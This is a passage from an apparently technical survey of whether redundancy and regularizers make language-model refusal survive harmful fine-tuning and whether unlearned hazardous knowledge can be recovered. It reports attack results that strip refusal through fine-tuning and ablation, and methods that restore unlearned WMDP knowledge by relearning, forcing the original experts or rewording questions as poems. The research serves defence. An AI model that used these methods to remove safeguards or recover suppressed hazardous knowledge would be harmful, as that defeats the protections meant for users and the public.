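| GLM-4.7-Flash | 14.3%, 2.9% | 48.0%, 25.5% | 40.8%, 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.7%, 1.1% | 5.9%, 13.2% | 7.5%, 13.6% |

In the first two models, losing routed neurons did the most damage before SEAL, and losing shared neurons did the most damage afterwards. This is consistent with refusal having become concentrated in the shared experts. Refusal still became more durable overall, because no change in routing can bypass the shared experts. SEAL therefore also avoids the routing shortcut that Liang and colleagues found.

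SEAL made Qwen3.5 more vulnerable to the loss of routed neurons. Losing them barely affected the original model, but with SEAL it raised the attack success rate from 1.1% to 13.2%, more than twice the original model's rate. Meng and colleagues suspect that the shared expert, which has only 512 neurons per layer, was too small to compensate, and that training it had disturbed the routing. When harmful fine-tuning was combined with the loss of routed neurons, SEAL lowered the attack success rate by only one point, from 78.4% to 77.4%.

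One comparison favours spreading. In Qwen1.5-MoE, with both kinds of neurons switched off, the success rate was 25.9% when safety training was applied to three routed experts, 16.6% when it was applied to the shared experts, and 4.8% when it was applied to both. Training both also meant training more weights, although training ten routed experts instead of three brought no improvement. Against disguised requests, training both did only slightly better than training the shared experts alone when the neurons were off (48.1% against 50.1%), and did worse when no neurons were off (61.8% against 56.5%). Meng and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning attacks on these versions, so they again showed a benefit from spreading only under ablation.

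### Whether safety has its own part of weight space

If refusal occupied its own region of weight space, developers could reinforce that region, or keep later training out of it. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tried the first option. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and split the difference ΔW for each matrix into separate directions, ordered by strength. In Llama 2 7B, adding only the six strongest directions per matrix to the base model restored nearly all of its refusal. They then extended the safety-trained model further along those k directions:

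$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

With α = 1.25 and k = 6, the strongest part of the safety update becomes 2.25 times as large. This requires no training. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning on different data.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
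| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience | 84% | 42% |

LoX strengthens refusal along a few directions instead of spreading it over more. The toy model suggests why this could help. If refusal fails when the signal drops below 0.5, a single copy at η = 0.01 lasts 69 steps when the signal starts at 1 and 150 steps when it starts at 2.25. When Perin and colleagues extended the whole safety update, the model produced nonsense sooner, and the best results always came from extending a limited number of directions.

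A stronger signal only delays the loss of refusal. At the highest learning rate tested on the mathematics data, the model with LoX did no better than the ordinary model and at one point did worse. In a Llama 2 model with about a third as much safety training, LoX raised the success rate of the 10-example attack from 69% to 81%. For Mistral 7B, it lowered the success rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only 3 percentage points.

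Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, questioned whether such directions are specific to safety. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, then kept only the part of each weight change along the strongest directions of the earlier safety update. Keeping these directions generally preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping random ones, but also more of the harm. Some differences were small. When three quarters of the directions were kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 out of 5 for harmfulness with the strongest directions and 3.56 with random ones.

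They also mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the weight change along the safety directions. Harmfulness fell, and so did accuracy in mathematics. Finally, they compared the main directions of pairs of weight changes, using

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ main directions of each change. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies entirely within the span of the other. If safety had its own region, harmful fine-tuning and safety training should overlap the most, since one undoes the other. Instead, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematics training.

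Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety region in the activations either. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence for a refusal direction, because they compared the many directions that hold most of the variation for each set of prompts. Two sets can vary within much the same space and still differ clearly along one line inside it. Their results also don't rule out LoX, which requires directions that matter for refusal, but those directions can matter for other things too.

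The shared directions could explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. Learning mathematics changes weights along directions that refusal also depends on, so refusal can shift without any harmful example in the data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that during ordinary fine-tuning, the activation directions that carry refusal drifted, their geometry became distorted, and updates for the new task increasingly interfered with them. Preserving this structure during fine-tuning kept attack success rates close to those of the original models. Spreading refusal across several directions might not protect it if they all drift together.

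### Training with disturbances, and independent tests

Like dropout, *Vaccine* (2024) disturbs the network during training. It describes itself as the first defence against harmful fine-tuning. According to the later *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), each *Vaccine* training step has two passes. The first finds the disturbance to every layer's activations that would most degrade the safety answers, and the second trains the model to give those answers despite it. *Vaccine* reported much less harmful output after attacks on several open models, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

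This perturbation is closer to latent adversarial training than to dropout, because it is chosen to do the most damage rather than at random. It also imitates only part of what fine-tuning does. A model can learn to keep refusing under one bounded change to its activations and still stop refusing after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each computed from the weights the previous step produced.

Developers of such defences tend to report better results than independent testers find. A review by Casper and others, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), noted that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, whereas the best defences in outside tests lasted several hundred. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open models, and tried many settings of each attack. They counted only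 attacks after which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one of these attacks.

Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including ReFAT and latent adversarial training. Neither of those two preserved refusal in the worst case. This is the closest independent evidence on whether training under disturbance makes refusal survive fine-tuning, and it is discouraging. It doesn't settle whether stronger methods would work, because both defences had also protected inconsistently against directional ablation. The test did not include Coalson and Hong's models, which kept refusing after ten directions were removed.

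Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to ablation either. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that directional ablation could still remove much of the refusal from models defended against fine-tuning.

### Weight decay and later training

Models pretrained with more than the default weight decay learn more from later fine-tuning, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. The result held across different fine-tuning learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays. The pretrained models being compared differed only in weight decay, so the effect is causal. The evidence for the paper's explanations, such as more linearly separable representations and less overfitting to the pretraining text, is correlational.

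For the safety task, the study mixed 20,000 general instructions with between 300 and 2,000 safety examples, then rated the harmfulness of answers to 100 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 4. This measures how well the model learned to refuse, but the study didn't test how easily that refusal could be removed.

The researchers also measured how much of a model's earlier ability on language and common-sense tests survived fine-tuning. Models that learned new tasks more easily sometimes lost more of that ability. If refusal behaves the same way, strong weight decay in pretraining would also make it easier to overwrite. Refusal could be even more fragile, since a model learns it from far fewer examples.

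Weight decay during fine-tuning probably matters much less. At the study's learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink a weight by only 0.1%. Pulling the weights towards their original values instead of zero sounds more protective, and the update would be

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,u - \eta\,\lambda\,(w - w_0)$$

where w₀ is the weight before fine-tuning and u is the optimizer's nudge. The weight stops moving when it is u/λ away from w₀. With Adam and similar optimizers, u is about 1 when the gradient keeps pointing the same way, so λ = 0.1 would let a weight move by 10, far more than fine-tuning needs. Holding it within 0.01 would take a λ of about 100, and at that strength the model might struggle to learn anything new. Anchoring the first few output tokens or the refusal directions, as Qi and colleagues and *RefusalGuard* did, constrains refusal more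 selectively, but an attacker with the weights can leave out any of these anchors.

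## Whether redundancy helps unwanted capabilities survive unlearning

If spare copies protect refusal, they could also protect capabilities that developers want to delete. Unlearning might suppress only the most active copies of a capability, leaving others that brief retraining or a different route through the network could bring into use. If so, any regularizer that adds copies would make unlearning less reliable.

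The studies below provide only indirect evidence. They measure how well unlearning works or how much knowledge returns afterwards, and some apply a regularizer during unlearning. None varies dropout, weight decay or load balancing in training and then compares how well the resulting models unlearn. The closest controlled result is still from model editing, where dropout in pretraining made facts slightly harder to change.

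### What would count as evidence

Fast relearning is weak evidence that copies of a capability survived unlearning. In the earlier toy model, ten copies lost half their signal about ten times as fast as a single copy, because each training step moved all of them. For the same reason, if unlearning has reduced every copy to zero, ten copies regain half the signal about ten times as fast as one, as long as the earlier processing that feeds them survives.

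Dormant backups would help an unwanted capability survive unlearning only if they stayed inactive throughout unlearning but brief training or a different route could then activate them. A backup that became active as soon as the main copy failed would keep producing the right answers during unlearning, so unlearning would go on to suppress it too.

To show that redundancy helps a capability survive unlearning, researchers would have to find a second part of the original model that can produce the capability on its own, show that unlearning barely changed that part, and show that the recovered capability depends on it. They could test that dependence by switching the part off after relearning.

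The main rival explanation is that unlearning may leave the knowledge in place and block its path to the output, so relearning only has to remove the block. This could happen even if the model stored only one copy of the knowledge. The relearning data may also simply teach the model the subject again.

### What ordinary unlearning leaves unchanged

Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test that mostly rules out the possibility that a model is learning the facts again during retraining. Researchers make the model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on 80% of them, and test it on the other 20%, which are chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. If the model recovers facts it was not retrained on, it must have kept some information about them.

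Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used this test on Llama 3.1 8B and tracked what happened inside the model. They recorded the outputs of its MLPs on the text to be forgotten and ranked the directions by how much the outputs varied along them. A few dominant directions held most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor components. For each direction v_k, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning was reversed by relearning:

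$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

Here h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. A value of 1 means relearning completely reversed the change.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern was similar for several unlearning methods.

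Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which recovery along direction k after T steps is about 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T), where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. High-variance directions carry features that many texts share, so training on some of the forgotten facts also restores those features for the others.

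According to the paper's theorem, the typical change along a direction is proportional to how much the activations normally vary along it. The minor components therefore change little in absolute terms, but about as much as the dominant ones relative to their size, so they are not an untouched second copy. The recovery also comes from reversing the changes that unlearning made, whereas under the hypothesis, untouched parts would take over. This fits the rival explanation better, since a single damaged mechanism could recover in the same way.

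### Aiming unlearning at the minor components

If changes to minor components last longer, unlearning should make more of its changes there. Xiao and colleagues did this by removing the average activation's direction and the strongest few other directions before computing the unlearning loss:

$$h_{\perp} = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\,v_k$$

They added this step to two existing methods. RMU pushes a model's activations on forbidden text towards a random vector, and MLP Breaking penalises MLP outputs that still point in the same direction as the original outputs. They also tried both methods with CIR, an earlier technique that filters common directions out of each weight update.

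The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing gives 25%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | After unlearning, minor components targeted | After relearning, minor components targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
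| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Targeting minor components did little by itself and more in combination with CIR. For MLP Breaking, though, most of the improvement came from CIR, which lowered accuracy after relearning by almost 19 points. Targeting minor components lowered it by another 6. The best combination lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.4 points.

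The choice of directions mattered. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, no better than without the step. Removing directions from the middle of the ranking gave 36.9%.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The cybersecurity set has 203 questions, so the held-out fifth contains only about 40. Among models that had forgotten equally well, the targeted version still did better after relearning (32.6% against 38.9%), but it had also gone through 208 unlearning steps instead of 96. Some of its durability could come from the longer training.

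They also tried a stronger attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 28.7% with the best combination, and from 19.1% to 35.8% without the added step. The test shows that the changes to minor components are hard to reverse even for someone who knows what to restore, although a real attacker who had the original model wouldn't need to attack the unlearned one.

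For regularizers, this suggests that the number of directions carrying a capability may matter less than how strongly activations vary along them. Theory predicts that dropout and weight decay both concentrate signals in fewer directions. If this strengthens the dominant directions, ordinary unlearning might become easier to reverse, contrary to the view that compression helps deletion. This is speculation, because none of these experiments changed the regularizer in pretraining.

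### How far the weights move, and which ones

According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), Siddiqui and others argued in 2025 that a model resists relearning better when unlearning moves its weights farther from the original. The distance is the length of the total weight change, ‖θ_u − θ_o‖. This would make sense if the model stored many copies of the knowledge, since a larger change is more likely to reach them all.

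The distance a model's weights move can also be a misleading measure of unlearning. Shrinking every weight by 1%, as weight decay does over many steps, moves the model by 1% of its total weight norm without targeting any particular knowledge. Random noise can move it much farther and only break it.

Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether unlearning changes the right weights. For the weight W_ij that connects input channel j to output i, they compare how active the channel is on text to be forgotten, $x_j^f$, and on text to be retained, $x_j^r$:

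$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

If a channel is three times as active on the text to be forgotten, F is nine times R for every weight the channel feeds. The FRAG score is the cosine similarity between F and the squared weight changes, minus the cosine similarity between R and the same squared changes. It is high when unlearning mainly changes the weights that matter for the forgotten material.

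This should predict durability because the gradient for W_ij contains the activity of channel j as a factor. If the channel is inactive on ordinary text, training on such text can hardly change the weight, so it can't easily undo an edit there. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has some of the forgotten material, because that material activates the channel again.

To test it, Chen and colleagues used several methods to make two Llama 3.2 models unlearn facts about fictional authors. They then retrained the models on both forgotten and retained material and measured how much of the forgotten text returned. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Without the six models made by the researchers' own method, the correlations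 were −0.74 and −0.10.

FRAG is much better at distinguishing types of unlearning than at ranking similar methods. Methods that set selected weights to zero had average scores between 0.39 and 3.74, while those that slightly change nearly all the weights scored at most 0.007. Within this second group, RMU had the highest average score in both models and also the largest average recovery, although a higher score should predict less recovery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score distinguishes these methods only coarsely.

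The paper's own unlearning method sets weights with high F and low R to zero. It lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after retraining on ordinary text. With RMU, the same retraining raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. But the pruned model's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, and it still answered the cybersecurity questions far better than chance.

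The remaining knowledge could be in spare copies, or in weights that the method left alone because other tasks also need them. Retraining on ordinary text didn't bring more of it back, so this experiment gives no sign of dormant copies. An attack using some of the forgotten cybersecurity material would be a better test.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, favours solutions where small changes to the weights make little difference to the loss. That makes it a regularizer. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to the forgetting part of unlearning:

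$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

At each step, the method finds the small weight change δ that would restore the most knowledge, computes the forgetting gradient at the changed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty of ρ times the length of the forgetting gradient, which steers training toward weights where no small change restores much of the knowledge.

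Fan and colleagues unlearned biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B using NPO, a method that treats the text to be forgotten as answers to avoid. They then retrained the models on a few examples of that text. They also tested a version that added random noise to the weights instead of the most damaging change. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| Unlearning | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
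|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with random noise | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |

SAM slowed recovery considerably but lowered the MMLU score by 2 points. Random noise helped less, especially against the longer attacks. It resembles dropout more than SAM does, though Fan and colleagues added the noise to the weights during unlearning, not to the activations during pretraining.

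Which layers unlearning changes may also matter. RMU resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM, and Fan and colleagues suggest this is because RMU changes only three layers while an attacker can retrain all of the model's layers. The unchanged layers might hold other copies of the knowledge, or they might equally learn to compensate for the three damaged layers. The result doesn't show which explanation is right.

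SAM's benefit was inconsistent in later tests. Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy after relearning in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding SAM to NPO lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 61.9% on biology but made no useful difference on cybersecurity (57.1% without SAM, 57.7% with it). Adding SAM to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 28.5% on cybersecurity, a better result than targeting minor components gave, but raised it from 29.7% to 31.4% on biology. Adding SAM to RMU and CIR lowered biology accuracy from 47.6% to 33.0%, but MMLU fell by more than 6 points.

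Differences in the attacks may explain part of the conflict. In their main tests, Fan and colleagues retrained a model for one to three passes over at most 60 examples, whereas Xiao and colleagues made 100 passes over most of the forgotten material. SAM prepares a model for only one small weight change, so it may delay relearning without preventing it, much as defences trained with bounded disturbances failed to preserve refusal in long fine-tuning attacks.

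A flat loss is also weak evidence about whether copies of the knowledge remain. Unlearning may have damaged every nearby way of producing the knowledge, or many parts of the network may now help to suppress it, so that a small change can't disable them all. In the second case, SAM would have built redundancy into the suppression and left the knowledge intact.

### Grokked models and weight decay

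If weight decay removes wasteful circuits, a model trained with stronger weight decay should have fewer copies of a capability for unlearning to miss. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) seems to support this, since Varma and colleagues attribute grokking, the late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, to weight decay.

Liang and Li saved image classifiers at the usual stopping time and again after grokking, then applied the same unlearning methods to both versions. In the main experiment, the models had to forget 15% or 50% of the images in two of ten classes. The table shows results for a ResNet at 15%. Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse on the images to be forgotten, and SCRUB trains a model to differ from the original on those images while matching the original on the rest.

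| Model and method | Accuracy on images to forget | Accuracy on images to retain |
|---|---|---|
| Early, SCRUB | 86.3% → 85.4% | 79.3% → 78.5% |
| Grokked, SCRUB | 100% → 79.5% | 100% → 89.7% |
| Early, gradient ascent | 86.3% → 75.6% | 79.3% → 75.2% |
| Grokked, gradient ascent | 100% → 70.9% | 100% → 81.0% |

The paper bases its claim on final accuracy, which was lower for the grokked models than for the early models on the images to forget and higher on those to retain. But the grokked models also started with much higher accuracy on both sets, and they lost more accuracy on the retained images. With gradient ascent, the grokked model lost 19 points on the retained images and 29 on the images to forget, compared with 4 and 11 for the early model. Its forgetting was therefore less selective with gradient ascent, though it was more selective with SCRUB.

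Lower accuracy on the forgotten images isn't always better. On a second dataset, a classifier retrained from scratch without those images still recognised 84% of them, because it had learned from similar ones. Gradient ascent reduced the grokked model's accuracy on them to 6%, far below the retrained classifier's.

The paper's internal measurements fit the idea that grokking separates what the model has learned. In the early ResNet, the gradients for forgotten and retained images had a cosine similarity of 0.999, so almost any update for one would affect the other. After grokking, the similarity was 0.426. This is evidence that different pieces of knowledge overlap less, but not that each piece has fewer copies.

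The experiments also don't test weight decay. The image experiments all used a weight decay of 0.0005, and the two saved models differ only in how long they trained. The grokked models therefore trained five to six times as long under the same weight decay, but they also went through five to six times as many gradient updates. To separate the effect of weight decay from that of the extra updates, researchers would have to train models with different weight decay to similar accuracy and then unlearn the same data from each.

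Liang and Li compared grokked classifiers with classifiers trained using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). On the second dataset, accuracy on forgotten images after gradient ascent was 11.8% for the early model, 8.7% for the SAM model and 6.4% for the grokked model. By the paper's measure, flatness therefore explains only part of the difference between the early and grokked models.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Phi-1.5 didn't grok when Liang and Li fine-tuned it on facts about fictional authors, so they looked for "local grokking", meaning examples whose loss barely fell after the twentieth of 100 passes. They compared these with examples whose loss fell substantially. After gradient ascent on 50 examples, a score for how easily the text could be extracted fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for the locally grokked examples and to 0.518 for the others. All the examples came from one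 model with one training history, so the comparison concerns which facts are easier to forget and doesn't test the effect of weight decay.

Liang and Li measured forgetting, retained accuracy and some privacy attacks, but their comparisons do not include relearning. A model that forgets more easily might also relearn more easily. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that strong weight decay in pretraining makes a model learn more readily later, which might help an attacker's retraining as much as a developer's unlearning. The view that compression makes deletion easier therefore has some theoretical support but no controlled test here.

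### Unlearning that changes the route

In a mixture-of-experts model, unlearning can take the same kind of shortcut as safety training. It can reduce its loss by routing questions about a forbidden subject to experts that lack the relevant knowledge, which hides that knowledge but leaves it unchanged in the experts that store it.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified this effect in *SEUF* and called it expert selection shift. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, between 6 and 9 of the 64 experts in a layer handled most of the tokens from a narrow subject. As unlearning went on, the model used fewer of the experts it had originally chosen for that subject. This happened even with the routers frozen, because each router's input comes from earlier layers, which unlearning had changed.

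The table shows their results for Qwen1.5-MoE with gradient ascent, using WMDP for the knowledge to be removed.

| What unlearning could change | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 41.9% | 59.8% |
| Experts and routers | 29.5% | 33.9% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% |
| One expert and its router, with SEUF | 29.9% | 50.1% |

The third row shows most clearly that a low score needn't mean the knowledge is gone. Training only the routers reduced WMDP accuracy to about the level of guessing but left every expert unchanged, so putting the old routers back would restore the original model. This version also lost half its MMLU score, so it had become worse at almost everything, not just the targeted subject.

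SEUF finds the expert that the router weights most heavily on the forbidden text and unlearns only that expert and its router. An extra loss keeps the router selecting that expert, so that unlearning cannot bypass it. This preserved far more of Qwen's general ability. In DeepSeek, the MMLU score was 51% after unlearning one expert, 47% after unlearning six in the same layer, and 29% after unlearning three in different layers.

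According to Zhuang and colleagues, rerouting lowers the score because the newly chosen experts lack the target knowledge. The results therefore don't show that several experts hold copies of the same knowledge. If the newly chosen experts had copies, rerouting would not stop the model from answering. With redundancy across experts, unlearning could therefore require changing the experts themselves, and there would be more of them to change.

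In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether knowledge survives in bypassed experts. They first measured how much ordinary unlearning disrupts routing. Their score is the number of experts the router picks for a token both before and after unlearning, divided by the number it picks at either time. If it picks eight each time and four are the same, the score is 4/12. On text that the models were supposed to retain, the score fell to between 0.21 and 0.45 with four unlearning methods. A score of 0.21 would mean that only about three of eight experts stayed the same.

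GRIP restricts changes to the router but not to the experts. Each expert has a row of router weights, and multiplying that row by a token's activations gives the expert's score. GRIP removes any part of a row's update that would change the score on retained text for which the model originally chose that expert. On other retained text, the score can change, but not enough for the expert to displace one that was originally chosen. GRIP kept the routing score at 0.94 or higher and, with RMU, raised accuracy on retained knowledge from 35% to 65%.

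Freezing the routers worked much less well, with a routing score of 0.57 and retained accuracy of 32%. This agrees with the earlier finding that routing choices shift even when the router weights do not.

Zhu and colleagues then forced the unlearned models to use the experts the original model would have chosen for each forbidden question. In separate tests, they changed the prompt instead of the routing. The table shows accuracy on the cybersecurity questions.

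| Unlearning | Normal use | Original experts forced | Five worked examples in the prompt | Question reworded as a poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| GRIP | 24% | 27% | 28% | 29% |

Forcing the model to use its original experts recovered 11 points after ordinary unlearning, 8 after SEUF and 3 after GRIP. This is the best evidence that changing the route can restore knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts. But the route that restored it was the original one, so a single intact copy that unlearning bypassed would be enough to explain the recovery.

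The experiment also suggests that rerouting accounts for only part of the effect of unlearning. Zhu and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-30B, which is larger and newer than Qwen1.5-MoE and presumably scored higher before unlearning than that model's 42%. If so, forcing the old route recovered only part of the model's original knowledge. Unlearning may have erased the rest, or the old experts may no longer work well with the altered layers around them. Changing the prompt recovered about as much as forcing the old route. Either the new prompts led back to the original experts, or some of the knowledge was still available through the new ones.

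### One expert or several

Zhu and colleagues dispute SEUF's assumption that unlearning one expert is enough. They suggest that knowledge remains in the other experts the model originally used, which would explain why forcing the model to use those experts recovers 8 points after SEUF. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, also found that text to be forgotten heavily activates several experts in DeepSeek and Qwen models. Many of those experts process little of the retained text, which creates a second problem.

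Unlearning usually combines a loss that damages forbidden knowledge with one that protects everything else. An expert receives a gradient only from tokens that the router sends to it. If p_f and p_r are the shares of forgotten and retained tokens that reach an expert, the gradient of its combined loss is

$$-\,p_f\,\bar{g}_f + \lambda\,p_r\,\bar{g}_r$$

where the two $\bar{g}$ terms are the average gradients from those tokens and λ sets the strength of the protection. An expert that handles 30% of the forgotten tokens but only 3% of the retained ones gets ten times as much weight on damage as on protection when λ is 1. Raising λ to 10 would correct this for that expert but would overprotect an expert that handles 30% of both.

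The unlearning method TRACE selects every expert used unusually heavily on the text to be forgotten. It then gives more weight to the retained tokens that reach those experts, so that the pressure to preserve the experts' other abilities better matches the pressure to forget. On WMDP, TRACE scored 9% higher in relative terms on general ability than the strongest alternative at a similar level of forgetting. The evaluation measures forgetting and general ability but not relearning, so it doesn't show whether unlearning more experts leaves less knowledge to recover.

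Heavy use of several experts is also poor evidence that each holds a copy of the capability, since each may contribute a different part of the answer. In that case, removing any one of them would make the answer worse. How often a router uses an expert may be as poor a guide to the knowledge stored in that expert as it is to the expert's role in refusal.

Load balancing could help unwanted capabilities survive unlearning if it spreads a subject over more experts, particularly when developers apply it within each sequence. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without the load-balancing loss, unlearning one subject from both versions, and then forcing each to use the experts that handled the subject before unlearning. If unlearning does miss more when a subject is spread out, developers would have a reason to confine dangerous knowledge to a known part of the network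 during training.

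## Training that concentrates a capability so that it can be deleted

If spare copies make a capability hard to remove, keeping it in one known place during training should make it easy to remove. Several groups have tried this by choosing in advance which parts of a network can learn from which data, then deleting the parts that learned the capability. Their experiments directly test whether knowledge can be confined, but they are only indirect evidence about refusal and about regularizers in normal use.

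### Dropout with a fixed mask

Dropout's mask can depend on the training example instead of being random, so that a given example always switches off the same neurons. The output a_j of neuron j then becomes

$$a_j' = m_j(s)\,a_j$$

where s is the example. For a shared neuron, m_j(s) is always 1. For any other neuron, it is 1 on the few examples assigned to that neuron and 0 on the rest.

Random dropout favours an equal split across components because any of them may be missing when it is needed. Under a fixed mask, the neurons assigned to an example are always on when that example comes up, so a copy elsewhere doesn't help. Those neurons are off for most other examples, so widely shared patterns are better learned in the shared neurons.

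In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) called this method example-tied dropout and tested it on image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. After training, they switched off every neuron that was not shared.

| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced | Accuracy on new images |
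|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Accuracy on correctly labelled training images also fell, by 9 points on CIFAR-10, but most of the images the network newly misclassified were ambiguous or unusual. A network with ordinary dropout still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10. Ordinary dropout leaves no marked neurons to delete, so that comparison doesn't test deletion.

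Maini and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind each prediction in a normally trained classifier. On average, they had to remove about 5 neurons to change the prediction for a mislabelled image and 16 for a correctly labelled one. These neurons were scattered over many layers. Memorised labels therefore already had little redundancy, and the fixed mask helped mainly by putting the memorisation in a known location.

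### Memorization sinks

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) adapted the method to language models. In their small-scale tests, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer were shared and 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each training sequence had an ID that switched on the same 30% of the pool (9% of the layer) every time the sequence appeared. After training, they removed the whole pool.

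The training data contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. A normally trained model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. With its sinks removed, the new model's loss on those stories was about two thirds that of a model that had never memorised them, so the shared neurons had evidently memorised something too. Without its sinks, the new model predicted unfamiliar stories about as well as the normally trained model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on general text, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unfamiliar stories.

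Ghosal and colleagues argue that the shared neurons memorise less because training on other text keeps overwriting what they have learned. For example, if each step on other text erased 5% of what an active neuron had memorised about a story, a shared neuron would keep 13% by the time the story returned 40 steps later, while a sink active on only 30% of the other text would keep about 55%. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found the same kind of overwriting in normally trained Pythia models, where conflict with other training text made the models forget repeated sequences.

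If a story's ID changed at random every time the story appeared, the method would become ordinary dropout on the pool. Ghosal and colleagues found that changing the ID 10% of the time did little harm, but changing it 50% of the time left clearly more memorisation in the shared neurons. Whether dropout spreads a capability or confines it therefore depends on how the developer chooses the masks.

A capability can sometimes be removed without first being confined to one part of the model. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports that pruning attention heads cut the reproduction of memorised text by 44% to 94%. Pruning different selections of heads had this effect, which suggests that the memorisation was spread across many of them. Spreading a behaviour across a model protects it only if the parts left after pruning can still produce it, and here they often couldn't.

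### Blocking gradients instead of activations

Gradient routing, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leaves the network's output unchanged and controls which parts learn from it. If a is a layer's activation and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

$$m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, but only the part of the network where m is 1 learns from that example.

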